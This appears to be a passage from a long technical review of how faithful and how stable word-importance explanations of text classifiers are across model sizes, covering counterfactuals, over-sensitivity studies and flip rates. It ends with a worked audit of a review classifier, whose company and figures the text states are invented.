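| Qwen, 32B | 89% | 94% |
| Qwen, 72B | 87% | 94% |

The gains were uneven, so the average of 11.9 points per doubling is a poor guide to how much a still larger model would improve. On film reviews, Llama improved by 44 points between 3 and 8 billion parameters but not at all between 8 and 70 billion, a range of more than three doublings. Qwen stopped improving at 32 billion on both tasks.

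The confidence interval is probably too narrow, because the 60 results behind it come from only ten models. Kalyvas and colleagues call the analysis descriptive evidence. The two smaller Llama models also come from release 3.2, while the two larger ones come from 3.1. Still, the gap between the smallest and largest models is very large in both families.

The larger models succeeded without rewriting more of the text. With the basic prompt, the largest Llama model's edited film reviews were closer to the originals than the smallest model's, and its edits fell more often within text that people had marked as evidence.

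Of the prompts tested, the one that had the model list the important words first and then change only those gave the highest overlap with human evidence in 15 of 20 combinations of model and dataset. However, it did not consistently make the edits more faithful to the model.

A model can edit a text to change its own label without using any information about how it works. If it can write a clearly negative review and classify it correctly, the edit will succeed, and the same edit would probably change any other good classifier's label too. A very small model may fail because it edits or classifies badly. Madsen and colleagues make the related point that a model could give self-consistent explanations just by imitating people well enough in both roles.

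### Explanations that help predict other answers

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested whether a model's written explanation helps an observer predict what it will do on a similar case. In one task, a model judges whether a patient has heart disease and explains its answer. Five other language models then predict its answer for a patient who differs in one or two details, first without the explanation and then with it. The score is

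gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the explanation raises the predictors' accuracy from 80% to 85%, it removes a quarter of their errors, so the gain is 0.25. Across 18 models and seven datasets, gains ranged from 0.11 to 0.37.

The gain rose with every increase in size among six Qwen 3 models and tended to rise with size in the Gemma 3 family. The proprietary models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google showed no clear trend. Mayne and colleagues suggest that weak models explain themselves badly, but that explanation quality is no longer linked to size above a modest level of capability. The plateaus in the Llama and Qwen counterfactual results fit this view.

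The share of explanations that misled all five predictors fell from 15.1% for the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen 3 to 7.4% for the 32-billion-parameter version. But the share was higher for Google's Gemini 3 Pro (7.8%) than for the lighter Gemini 3 Flash (5.8%).

This study also partly answers the objection that a model only needs to write well to produce helpful explanations. The model's own explanation helped the predictors more than one from another model that had given the same answer, even when the other model was stronger. This suggests that a model's own explanations contain some information that an outside model lacks.

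### Why these trends don't carry over to computed scores

The quality of a self-written explanation depends on how well the model follows instructions and writes, and both skills usually improve with size. LIME and leave-one-out need neither skill, so they can work on a model too small to describe its own decision sensibly. LIME's linear approximation misses the interaction between the words in "not bad" just as badly when the model can explain the phrase perfectly.

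The tests also measure different things. A counterfactual passes if one edit changes the label, and a written explanation scores well if it helps predict answers to other questions. Neither test measures whether a numerical ranking puts the right words first.

Llama results from two studies show that counterfactual success rates and deletion-test win rates can follow different trends as model size increases. Between the 3- and 8-billion-parameter versions, the share of successful counterfactuals on e-SNLI rose from 23% to 63%. In Basu and Chakraborty's deletion tests on the same dataset and model sizes, attention's win rate barely changed, while the gradient's rose by 13.5 points. On film reviews, the share of successful counterfactuals nearly doubled, while attention's win rate fell by about 19 points.

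## Over-sensitivity in large and small models

Over-sensitivity is a large change in a classifier's prediction, or in the attribution that explains it, after an edit that should not matter. Suppose someone corrects a typo in a positive review. If the probability of the positive label falls from 0.94 to 0.45, the prediction is over-sensitive. If the probability stays at 0.94 but the top-scored word changes, only the attribution is over-sensitive.

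A faithful attribution should usually change when the prediction changes, so in that case the over-sensitivity comes from the model. If the attribution changes but the prediction stays the same, the scoring method may be noisy, or the model may have reached the same label in a different way.

Essay-scoring systems were an early example of over-sensitivity. In *Automatic Essay Scoring Systems Are Both Overstable And Oversensitive*, Singla, Parekh and colleagues (2021) changed a predicted score by 50% by adding three words to a 350-word essay. The added words often appeared in training essays with a particular score, and integrated gradients gave them unusually high attribution scores. The attributions were useful here because they showed which words had misled the model.

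To test for over-sensitive word scores, Yin and colleagues search for synonym replacements that reorder the scores as much as possible while barely changing the prediction. For BERT on Yelp reviews, the rank correlation between the old and new scores was 0.80 for gradient length, 0.66 for leave-one-out and 0.00 for LIME. These figures are close to a worst case, and LIME's random sampling may partly explain its low correlation.

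### How a removal test can reward over-sensitivity

A model whose output changes sharply when its input text is damaged in any way will score well on comprehensiveness, because removing the top-scored words damages the text. The table shows two invented classifiers that assign the same probability to the same review.

| | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Full text | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Without the top-scored words | 0.20 | 0.50 |
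| Without as many random words | 0.30 | 0.85 |
| Comprehensiveness | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| Comprehensiveness of random words | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| Margin over random | 0.10 | 0.35 |

Classifier A has the higher comprehensiveness score, but most of the drop in its predicted probability would have happened whichever words the tester removed. The attribution for B is much better at identifying the words that matter.

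The margin slightly disadvantages A, because its probability could fall by only another 0.30 after the random removal. A's attribution achieved a third of the possible further drop (0.10 / 0.30), and B's achieved 41% (0.35 / 0.85), so B is still ahead, but by less. A large fall after random removal also doesn't prove over-sensitivity, since a random set of words will sometimes include "superb".

In Yin and colleagues' results on Yelp, LIME had a comprehensiveness of 0.511 for BERT and 0.378 for a BiLSTM, an older neural network that processes text in both directions. Random scores had a comprehensiveness of 0.166 for BERT and 0.035 for the BiLSTM. LIME's margin over random scores was almost the same for both models (0.345 and 0.343), so BERT's apparent lead disappears.

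Heyen and colleagues did not use a random baseline like the one in ICE, so their largest model may have had the highest comprehensiveness because it reacted more to the removal of any words.

### Do predictions become more over-sensitive with size?

There is little direct evidence that larger models are more over-sensitive than smaller ones. A few results support this claim, mostly on one benchmark, but most newer studies find that larger models are equally or less sensitive. Nearly all of this work uses exam questions, arithmetic or code instead of text classification, and much of it involves editing the whole prompt.

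The best-known support comes from Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues (2024), in *POSIX*. They give a model several versions of a prompt with the same intent and measure how much the probability of its responses depends on the version. For N prompts x and the model's responses y, the index is

ψ = [1 / (N(N − 1))] · Σᵢ Σⱼ (1 / Lⱼ) · | log [ P(yⱼ | xᵢ) / P(yⱼ | xⱼ) ] |

where Lⱼ is the number of tokens in response j. Suppose a model answers "B" to two versions of a question, with probability 0.8 for one and 0.4 for the other. The index is |log 0.5|, or 0.69, although the answer never changed. A model whose probabilities don't depend on the version scores zero.

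The comparison covers two sizes of OLMo and two of Llama-2. MMLU consists of multiple-choice exam questions, Alpaca of open-ended instructions, and BBH of difficult reasoning tasks. The "mixture" combines spelling errors, new templates and paraphrases.

| Task and edit | OLMo 1B | OLMo 7B | Llama-2 7B | Llama-2 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, spelling errors | 0.089 | 0.197 | 0.083 | 0.057 |
| MMLU, templates | 0.896 | 1.672 | 1.120 | 1.160 |
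| MMLU, paraphrases | 0.102 | 0.189 | 0.160 | 0.093 |
| MMLU, mixture | 0.602 | 1.134 | 0.821 | 0.677 |
| Alpaca, mixture | 0.358 | 0.448 | 0.271 | 0.249 |
| BBH, templates | 1.021 | 1.029 | 0.729 | 0.851 |

On MMLU, the larger OLMo was nearly twice as sensitive as the smaller one, or more, to every kind of edit. On Alpaca the two sizes were closer, and on BBH they were almost equal. The larger Llama-2 was less sensitive to spelling errors and paraphrases but slightly more sensitive to new templates on MMLU and BBH. Chatterjee and colleagues conclude only that more parameters do not necessarily reduce sensitivity, which is fair.

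The OLMo result on MMLU is weaker evidence of over-sensitivity than it looks. A small model that can't answer the questions and spreads its probability evenly over the four options would have a low index without being robust. The index also covers five generated tokens, so it includes changes in the text after the answer letter.

The template edits make changes such as replacing "Q:" with "QUESTION:", without changing the question itself. Someone who explains a classifier with a fixed prompt won't make such edits. Adding one worked example to the prompt also had a larger effect than most differences in model size. It lowered template sensitivity on MMLU from 1.12 to 0.51 for the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 and from 1.22 to 0.20 for Mistral.

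The strongest recent support comes from *Same Meaning, Different Scores* (2026), which covers 23 models. On MMLU, larger models tended to lose more accuracy after rewording, with a correlation of 0.84 between model size and the drop. But the correlation was −0.47 on SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset, and −0.67 on the medical benchmark AMEGA, so larger models tended to be more robust on both.

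Part of the MMLU correlation may come from how much accuracy each model had to lose. Guessing among four options gives 25%, so a small model with 30% accuracy can lose only five points before it reaches chance, while a large one with 80% can lose 55. This effect would also tend to produce positive correlations on the other two benchmarks, so it is unlikely to explain the negative correlations found there.

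### Newer evidence on irrelevant edits

*FLUKE* (2025) tests how small edits to arithmetic word problems affect Llama 3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. The average harm over ten kinds of edit was 9.2% for the smallest model, 2.5% for the middle one and 4.1% for the largest. These averages exclude negation, which can change what a problem asks. The paper describes the gains beyond 70 billion parameters as diminishing, but harm rose for six of the ten kinds of edit from the middle model to the largest. The differences are only a few points and could be due to chance.

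*TokSuite* (2025) provides a cleaner comparison, using models of the same design with 300 million, 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. Average accuracy on unedited text rose with model size from 78% to 93%, but robustness hardly changed. The largest model was somewhat more robust to noise, but there was almost no difference between sizes for the other categories of edit.

Splitting a text into different tokens changes a model's input without changing the text's characters or meaning. According to *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (2026), such splits reduced performance on multilingual question answering by 14.65% for the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 and by 10.84% for the 14-billion-parameter one. *TokDrift* (2025) tested changes to names and spacing in code that don't affect what a program does. The largest models were also usually the least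 sensitive to these changes, with one exception, but the differences were statistically significant only for spacing.

Adding irrelevant material also did little harm at any model size. *Fragile Thoughts* (2026) describes tests in which researchers inserted redundant steps into a model's reasoning. Robustness rose by only 0.006 with each tenfold increase in parameters because even the small models handled the extra steps well. The increase was 0.194 for arithmetic errors, but reacting to an error is not over-sensitivity.

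Larger models still make mistakes because of surface noise. *Brittlebench* (2026) describes the problem as "not fully mitigated by scale alone", which does not imply that scale makes it worse.

Model size may also affect where in the prompt edits have the most impact. *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (2026) measured how far an edit moved a model's internal representation. Smaller Qwen1.5 and Llama 3.2 models reacted more to edits in the second half of the prompt, and larger ones to edits in the first half. GPT-2 and Pythia, two older families, showed no such shift. A study that edits only one half could therefore find that sensitivity rises or falls with size, depending on which half is edited.

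Sensitivity also varies with architecture. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) measures how much editing a prompt changes the joint effects of groups of tokens, such as "not bad". Nine of ten dense models, which use all their parameters for every token, reacted more to added tokens than to altered ones. Five of six mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, reacted more to altered tokens.

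These results provide little evidence about whether word scores are stable, because an edit can change a model's internal computation without changing its output. In *How Perturbations Propagate*, Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that output measures did not fully capture some differences between kinds of edits, and they warn against basing a robustness claim on a single measure.

### Flip rates in six classifiers

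Zhang and colleagues at Workday compared the stability of word scores directly. They used leave-one-out to score the words in 200 texts from each of three datasets, then edited each text in 18 ways. With six models, this gave 64,800 cases. The table shows the flip rate, the share of cases in which the top-scored word changed. The last column includes only cases in which the predicted label stayed the same.

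| Model | SST-2 | AG News | IMDB | Average | Same label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, 110M | 0.413 | 0.422 | 0.590 | 0.475 | 0.471 |
| RoBERTa, 125M | 0.282 | 0.504 | 0.607 | 0.465 | 0.465 |
| Qwen 2.5, 7B | 0.148 | 0.127 | 0.168 | 0.147 | 0.125 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 0.149 | 0.111 | 0.189 | 0.150 | 0.133 |
| Qwen 2.5, 14B | 0.146 | 0.051 | 0.159 | 0.119 | 0.105 |
| Llama 3.1, 70B | 0.102 | 0.031 | 0.115 | 0.083 | 0.075 |

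The average was 0.470 for the two encoders, 0.149 for the 7- and 8-billion-parameter decoders and 0.083 for the largest Llama. At face value, this is the opposite of what the over-sensitivity claim predicts.

As Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, comparing these encoders with much larger decoders can't separate the effect of architecture from that of size. Only the two comparisons within a model family isolate size. Llama improved with size on all three datasets, but nearly all of Qwen's improvement came from AG News.

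The confidence intervals are probably too narrow. For the smaller Qwen on IMDB, the reported interval is 0.156 to 0.180, which is what 3,600 independent cases would give. But the cases come from only 200 reviews, each edited 18 times. If the edits of a review tended to have the same result, the interval would be closer to 0.12 to 0.22.

Many of the edits were also too substantial to count as irrelevant. The character edits changed 5, 10 or 20% of the characters, and at 20% the average word contains about one error. Word deletion removed up to a fifth of the text, sometimes including the top-scored word. Encoders had a flip rate of 0.834 under word deletion and 0.692 under shuffling, compared with 0.198 and 0.221 for decoders. Synonym replacement and translation into German and back should preserve the meaning, so they best fit the definition of over-sensitivity. Under these edits the two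 groups hardly differed, with flip rates of 0.027 to 0.030 for encoders and 0.021 to 0.022 for decoders.

### Could the flip rates measure something else?

The paper's equations identify the top-scored word by its position in the text, so a flip occurs whenever that position changes. "Superb" is the seventh word of the review at the start of this section. Deleting "but" makes it the sixth, which counts as a flip even if "superb" still has the highest score.

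This could account for most of the encoders' flips under word deletion. Suppose the tester deletes ten random words from a 200-word review, and the top word is equally likely to be anywhere in it. The top word keeps its position only if it survives (probability 0.95) and all ten deleted words come after it (probability 1/11 if it survives). The probability of both is about 0.09, so a perfectly stable attribution would have a flip rate of about 0.91, above the encoders' 0.834. The expected rate would be lower for shorter texts with fewer deletions.

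The decoders' rate of 0.198 is then the surprising one, because if the code follows the equations, the top position would have to be at or near the start of most texts to produce a rate this low.

Tied scores could produce a low flip rate even when the method has found nothing. When several words tie for the highest score, Zhang and colleagues choose the leftmost. Suppose a decoder is so confident that the measured probability of "positive" is 1 with or without any single word. Every word then scores zero, and the first is chosen. After almost any edit, the scores are still all zero and the first position is chosen again, so the flip rate is zero. This could happen, for example, if the software returned probabilities only for the most likely tokens and "negative" was not among them, because rescaling over the labels would then give "positive" a probability of exactly 1. If larger models are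 more confident, ties could also explain why flip rates fell with size.

Zhang and colleagues raise the concern that very confident predictions could look stable, so they keep only cases with an unchanged label. This doesn't remove the problem, because the most confident predictions are also the least likely to change. Their second check compares the top five words instead of the top one. The average overlap was 0.85 to 0.89 for the decoders and 0.60 to 0.62 for the encoders. But if every word ties for importance, the top five positions are always the first five, so the overlap would be high in that case too.

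The paper does not describe matching words between the original and edited texts or link to code, so the published results rule out neither problem. Counting ties, matching the unchanged words and scoring with log-odds instead of probabilities would help settle the question.

The low rates under back-translation are hard to explain whichever way the code compares words. Translating a text into German and back usually changes some words or their order, so the top word or its position should change fairly often. The rates may be low because many texts came back almost unchanged.

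It is also unclear whether the encoders had learned the tasks. RoBERTa kept its predicted label in 100.0% of cases on all three datasets, even though some texts had lost a fifth of their words. A classifier that gave every text the same label would produce this result, and an encoder with an untrained classification layer might do that. The paper reports neither the encoders' accuracy nor how the researchers fine-tuned them. If the encoders had not learned the tasks, their flip rates would be a poor basis for comparison.

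Zhang and colleagues also tested LIME on 180 cases with BERT and SST-2. Its flip rate was 0.744, compared with 0.589 for leave-one-out. They infer that the instability comes from the encoder architecture, but the test included no decoder for comparison, so it shows only that both methods were unstable on BERT.

The study provides no evidence that word scores become more over-sensitive as models get larger, and weak evidence that they become less so. It doesn't justify the recommendation to use a 70-billion-parameter decoder for audits, at an estimated 636 times the cost of BERT-base.

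### Noise, uncertainty and explanations

If a model is uncertain about a noisy text, a user might expect its word scores to be less sensible too. Marjanović, Augenstein and Lioma tested this in *Investigating the Impact of Model Instability on Explanations and Uncertainty* (2024), using BERT, RoBERTa, ELECTRA, GPT-2 and OPT, all with fewer than a billion parameters. They altered between 5 and 95% of the words with seven kinds of noise, including synonyms, keyboard slips and masks. They then scored the words with four gradient-based methods and compared the scores with the words people had highlighted.

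Synonyms and keyboard slips reduced accuracy and agreement with the highlights the least, and masking reduced them the most. A study of over-sensitivity that uses masking as its "small edit" will therefore make both models and explanations look more fragile than they would with ordinary typos.

A model's uncertainty was not a reliable sign that its word scores were implausible. On SST-2 with noise, greater uncertainty went with less plausible scores, with correlations between about 0 and −0.38. On HateXplain, a dataset of hate speech from social media, models agreed more with the human highlights when they were less certain, with positive correlations of up to 0.45 with noise and 0.57 without. Marjanović and colleagues suggest that training on noisy social-media text may be the reason. The SST-2 results come from only 62 annotated sentences, so the contrast between the datasets is less secure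 than the number of experiments suggests.

They measured how stable the word scores were by correlating them before and after adding noise to 5% of the text. The noise that hurt a model's accuracy most also tended to change its word scores most. They therefore argue that unstable scores can be a sign of an unstable prediction, rather than just a defect of the scoring method. This sign is most useful when nobody knows the correct label.

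Integrated gradients was the most stable method for the three encoders but not for GPT-2 or OPT. Marjanović and colleagues conclude that other methods are more robust as models grow. But GPT-2 and OPT are also the only decoders, so the difference could come from architecture rather than size. The OPT results also need checking, because two pairs of methods have correlations in the uncertainty analysis that match to three decimal places on every dataset, which is unlikely for different methods. The pairs are guided backpropagation with gradient times input, and integrated gradients with SmoothGrad.

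### When a model reacts too little

A model can also fail to react to edits that should matter. In *Can Large Language Models Explain Themselves?*, Huang, Mamidanna and colleagues (2023) found an extreme case with an early version of ChatGPT. They could not get token probabilities from the service, so they asked the model to write its label for a film review and a confidence between 0 and 1. They then used the written confidence to compute leave-one-out scores on 100 sentences.

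When the model had to explain its answer before giving it, removing a word left its confidence unchanged for 82.6% of words, compared with 54.5% when it gave the answer first. The sentences averaged 18.2 words, so only about three words per sentence had a nonzero importance score when the explanation came first.

In one example, the model's confidence on "One of the greatest family-oriented, fantasy-adventure movies ever" was 0.90. Removing "ever" did not change it, and then removing "greatest" lowered it only to 0.80. The confidence stayed at 0.80 until little remained besides "of the" and "movies", when it fell to 0.50.

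Huang and colleagues suggest that the model filled in the missing words as if they were typing errors, and that it wrote round numbers as a person would. Rounding can hide a real effect, because if the underlying confidence fell from 0.93 to 0.88, the model might write 0.9 both times. The zeros for four-fifths of the words therefore show that the written confidence didn't change, but the model may still have used those words.

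The flat responses also weakened the faithfulness tests, because a good ranking and a bad one get similar scores when most removals have no measurable effect. Comprehensiveness was between 0.15 and 0.27 for leave-one-out, LIME and the model's own word scores, and no method was clearly best across the five tests. Removing the top-scored word changed the label in only 7 to 18% of sentences, compared with about 25% for a fine-tuned RoBERTa in earlier work.

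Essay-scoring models can be both insensitive and over-sensitive. When Singla and colleagues deleted the 40% of words with the lowest importance scores from essays, one model's predicted score changed by less than 1%, even though the remaining text was no longer grammatical. Yet adding a few well-chosen words changed the scores of about 95% of essays.

*Small Edits, Big Consequences* (2025) tested both kinds of failure on programming tasks. In one set-up, models still wrote a correct program 85% of the time after heavy damage to the task description. But when an edit reversed the meaning of a task, such as changing "max" to "min", the models changed their answer only 54% of the time. These models would look very robust if they were tested only on edits that should not matter.

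## Checking the explanations of one classifier, step by step

Suppose a company labels customer reviews as positive or negative with a fine-tuned RoBERTa. Under each label, it shows users the five highest-scoring words with the caption "What influenced this rating most". It wants to switch to a prompted decoder with 8 billion parameters and keep showing these words. The company, its settings and its results are invented, but the call counts and margins of error would apply to any similar audit.

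### What the highlights claim

According to the caption, these five words mattered more than the rest of the review, so the team should test whether they matter more than five random words. If the caption were "Changing one of these words could change the rating", the team would instead test deleting each word on its own.

The test should also use five words, the number the users see. Basu and Chakraborty kept 20% of the tokens, which would be 46 words in a 230-word review. When they varied this share for one model's attention scores on French reviews, the win rate changed from 76.6% at 10% of tokens to 64.0% at 20% and 79.1% at 50%.

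Before testing any explanations, the team checks that the decoder labels reviews accurately with the chosen prompt. Basu and Chakraborty tried three prompts with GPT-2 on film reviews, and the prompt with the highest win rate for attention (75.4%) had an accuracy of only 20%.

### Access and methods

The team has RoBERTa's weights, but the decoder runs behind an internal service that returns only the probabilities of the two labels, rounded to two decimal places. The team therefore can't use the decoder's gradients or attention. It can't use log-odds either, because the service rounds a probability of 0.998 to 1.00, which has infinite log-odds.

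The team chooses leave-one-out and KernelSHAP, which need only probabilities and have different weaknesses. Leave-one-out misses redundant words, and KernelSHAP has sampling noise. The team uses both methods on both models, so that differences between the models can't come from using different methods.

Published recommendations can't replace this test. In Basu and Chakraborty's deletion tests on film reviews, three of the seven models, including the 8-billion-parameter Llama, had win rates between 42.6% and 54.0% with attention and with gradients, although they say in their guide that either method will work on long texts.

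### Removal operators and random sets

The team removes words in two ways, by deletion and by retrieval infill. It doesn't use mask tokens because they would suit RoBERTa but probably not the decoder. The two models split text into different tokens, so the team removes whole words and uses the same random sets of words and the same replacements for both models.

The team runs two tests, one that keeps only the five top-scored words and one that removes only those five. In both, the team compares these words with 50 random sets and counts a tie as half a win. With 50 sets, the win rate for one review has a standard error of up to 7 points, but averaging over 500 reviews reduces this to about 0.3. More sets would help only if the team wanted to judge each review separately.

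The team compares the probabilities directly because ICE's retention score can reverse the result. Suppose the decoder gives the predicted label a probability of 0.85 for the full review and 0.90 for an empty one. A set of words that yields a probability of 0.88 then has a retention of (0.88 − 0.90) / (0.85 − 0.90) = 0.4, while a set that yields only 0.80 has a retention of 2.0 and appears better.

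### Copies, prompts and edits

The team retrains RoBERTa twice with new seeds and writes two more prompts for the decoder to see how much the results depend on arbitrary choices. It repeats only KernelSHAP and the keeping test on these variants, using 100 reviews, which is enough to detect a large shift.

Zhang and colleagues report that auditors of human-resources and financial compliance systems flagged explanations from encoders because correcting a typo significantly changed the stated reason. To test for this kind of instability, the team makes two small edits to each of 200 reviews, one that adds a typo and one that replaces a word with a synonym. Neither edit changes a word that either method ranks in the top five for either model, since changing a highlighted word might reasonably change the list.

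Following Zhang and colleagues, the team gives every model the same edited texts. It also matches words between the two versions of each text and records ties.

### How many reviews

For a yes/no outcome, such as whether the top word changed, the 95% margin for the difference between two models is

1.96 × √[ p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n ]

if each model gets its own sample of n texts. When both rates are near 50%, the margin is about 14 points either way with 100 texts and 6 points with 500.

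Running both models on the same texts usually narrows the margin, because some reviews are difficult for both. Suppose the top word changes for both models on 190 of 500 reviews, only for RoBERTa on 75, only for the decoder on 50, and for neither on 185. The rates are 53% and 48%, and the paired margin is

1.96 × √[ 75 + 50 − (75 − 50)²/500 ] / 500 = 0.044, or 4.4 points

Without pairing, the margin of error would be 6.2 points, so the five-point gap, which is statistically significant with pairing, would be inconclusive. Separate samples would need about 1,000 reviews per model to match the paired precision. Pairing would not improve precision if the two models' outcomes were unrelated.

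Average win rates are usually more precise, because each review contributes a percentage instead of a yes or no. If those percentages have a standard deviation of 30 points, one model's average over 500 reviews has a margin of error of 2.6 points.

### What it costs

Leave-one-out on a 230-word review takes 231 calls to the model. The team runs KernelSHAP with 2,000 altered copies per review. The table lists the number of calls for each model.

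| Step | Calls |
|---|---|
| Leave-one-out on 500 reviews | 115,500 |
| KernelSHAP on 500 reviews | 1,000,000 |
| Keeping test: 500 reviews × 50 random sets × 2 operators | 50,000 |
| Removing test, same numbers | 50,000 |
| Top-scored words in both tests | 4,000 |
| Both methods on 200 reviews with 2 edits each | 892,400 |
| KernelSHAP again on 200 unedited reviews | 400,000 |
| 2 retrained copies or prompts, 100 reviews each | 420,400 |
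| Total | 2,932,300 |

The random sets account for only about 3% of the calls, so leaving them out would save little. Most of the calls come from KernelSHAP and from recomputing explanations after edits. A team that had enough compute only for leave-one-out would need 115,500 calls for the scores and 50,000 for the random sets in one test.

Basu and Chakraborty report a run time of about 15 minutes per model and dataset on an RTX 4090 graphics processor, with 500 texts and 50 random sets. If that time covers one operator, the processor handled 25,000 calls, or about 28 per second. At that speed, the decoder's part of the audit would take 29 hours. It would probably take longer, because many of its calls use nearly complete reviews.

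The team leaves out normalised AOPC because finding its limits with a beam size of 5 would take about 5 × 230² = 264,500 model calls per review, or 132 million for 500 reviews. Leaving it out weakens the comparison between the two models, although each model's win rate is still measured against its own response to random words.

Explanations also cost money after a classifier is released. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a decoder with 7 or 8 billion parameters costs 64 times as much to run as BERT-base. This matches the ratio of the models' parameter counts, 7 billion to 110 million, so it is probably not a measured price. By this estimate, one leave-one-out explanation from the decoder costs about as much as classifying 15,000 reviews with BERT-base.

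### What would stop the release

The team writes down its limits before it sees any results. At least one method must meet all three on the decoder:

- The win rate must be above 55% in both tests and with both operators, even at the lower end of its 95% interval.
- The top word may change in at most 20% of edited reviews whose label stays the same.
- Several words may tie for first place in at most 5% of reviews.

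These limits are judgement calls. The first is the line between "near-random" and "weakly faithful" on Basu and Chakraborty's scale, which is itself a convention. The other two depend on how much inconsistency the company thinks is acceptable for its users to see, and a system that screens job applicants would need stricter limits.

### The results and the verdict

All figures in this table are invented percentages. Where there are two, the first is for deletion and the second for infill.

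| | RoBERTa, leave-one-out | RoBERTa, KernelSHAP | Decoder, leave-one-out | Decoder, KernelSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate, keeping five words | 72 / 68 | 78 / 75 | 61 / 56 | 75 / 70 |
| Win rate, removing five words | 84 / 81 | 82 / 80 | 64 / 62 | 72 / 70 |
| Tie for first place | 1 | 0 | 38 | 0 |
| Top word changed after an edit, same label | 19 | 26 | 8 | 29 |
| Top word changed on a rerun without an edit | 0 | 17 | 0 | 23 |

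On the decoder, leave-one-out is more stable, but KernelSHAP has higher win rates. For such disagreements, Sarpong and Commey propose first checking that both methods explain the same output in the same units, then comparing the methods' references and ways of removing features, and then measuring each method's approximation error. Researchers should report that the methods really disagree only if all of these match.

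Both methods used the same rounded probabilities and whole words, so the first check passes. The second check fails because KernelSHAP removes many words at once, so we should expect some disagreement between the methods.

The third check explains most of the table. When the decoder is very confident, the service's rounding creates ties like those described in the previous section, and the software highlights the first five words of the review. This helps explain why the top word changed in only 8% of cases, a result that would have led a team measuring only stability to choose this method.

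Leave-one-out may still work on the decoder if the probabilities are not rounded. If the first five words do no better than random in the 38% of reviews with ties, their win rate there is 50%. The average win rate under infill for the other 62% must then be (56 − 0.38 × 50) / 0.62, or about 60%. But the decoder is most confident on the tied reviews, so the method may do worse on them even with exact probabilities.

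KernelSHAP meets every limit except the one for stability. The top word changed in 29% of edited reviews, but it also changed in 23% of reviews when the team reran the method on the same text. Most of the instability therefore probably comes from sampling, not from the decoder's response to typos, though users would see the changes in either case.

Neither method passes, so the team doesn't release the highlights. It can still switch to the decoder without them for now. Using 8,000 copies instead of 2,000 would roughly halve KernelSHAP's sampling error, but would take 8,000 calls per explained review. Asking the service's engineers for unrounded log-probabilities is a better first step, because leave-one-out could then use log-odds and would still take only 231 calls. The team should repeat the audit on 500 new reviews with the same limits, because it chose the fix after seeing the first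 results.

The audit doesn't show that the decoder's explanations are less faithful than RoBERTa's. In the keeping test with deletion, KernelSHAP's win rate is three points lower on the decoder, but it varied by more than twice that across the three copies of RoBERTa (73% to 80%) and across the three prompts (69% to 77%). These figures are also invented. The release fails because of the decoder's own results.

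### Tools

Software libraries can compute most of these scores, but few compare the top words with random ones. Captum, a PyTorch library, scores inputs, layers and individual neurons, but neither of its two metrics makes this comparison. Infidelity measures how badly the scores predict the effect of changing the input, and sensitivity measures how much the scores change after a small change to the input.

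Captum's *LLM Attribution Classes* describes a wrapper for decoders. It wraps methods that alter the text, including LIME, KernelSHAP and feature ablation, which removes one feature or group of features at a time. By default, the wrapper explains the log-probability of the generated text.

ferret works with models from Hugging Face, a widely used model-sharing platform, and offers gradients, integrated gradients, SHAP and LIME. ferret's *Benchmarking* lists three faithfulness measures: AOPC comprehensiveness, AOPC sufficiency and the rank correlation with leave-one-out scores. The first two are raw scores, so the user has to add a random baseline. The third rewards methods for resembling leave-one-out, which would count against KernelSHAP on a review with redundant praise.

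Inseq explains generated text, so it could suit a prompted decoder but not a classification layer like RoBERTa's. *Interpreto* (Poché, Mullor and colleagues, 2025) reports that Inseq has no faithfulness metrics. This is probably reliable, because the first author of Inseq's paper is also an author of *Interpreto*.

Interpreto is a newer library that handles both kinds of classifier. It has ten scoring methods, including leave-one-out and KernelSHAP, and scores whole words by default. Its two faithfulness metrics, insertion and deletion, measure how the output changes as words are added or removed in order of importance. Poché and colleagues plan to add AOPC but don't mention random word sets. Interpreto explains logits by default, so its scores for a model may differ from Captum's even for a method with the same name.

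Basu and Chakraborty released the ice-faithfulness package with their paper, and it includes random sets. The team would probably write its own code for the decoder, because Interpreto and ferret need a model they can load, not a remote service. Leave-one-out and the random-set tests require little more than a loop over edited reviews.

### What to report

Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for studies that use word-importance scores, and stress that it is not an agreed standard. It covers the model, method and evidence but doesn't specifically ask for the prompt, the random sets or the limits for release. For another team to repeat this audit, the report should state:

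- **Claim:** the caption, the number of words shown and the limits for release, with the date the team set them.
- **Model:** the exact version, plus the training data and seed for RoBERTa, and the full prompt, label words and sampling temperature for the decoder.
- **Output:** whether the scores explain a probability, log-odds or a logit, and any rounding.
- **Units:** how the team combined tokens into words, and whether it dropped negative scores or rescaled them before display.
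- **Removal:** the operators, the reference text, the source of replacement words and the words it blocked.
- **Computation:** the number of copies, random seeds, library versions and any settings changed from the defaults.
- **Reviews:** how the team chose them, how long they are and which ones it excluded.
- **Tests:** the number of words kept or removed, the number of random sets and the treatment of ties.
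- **Edits:** the edited texts themselves and the rule for matching words between versions.
- **Results:** every combination of model, method and operator, including failures, with paired margins for differences between models.
- **Missing checks:** for example, the team could randomise RoBERTa's weights to confirm that the scores change, but the service offers no way to do this for the decoder.
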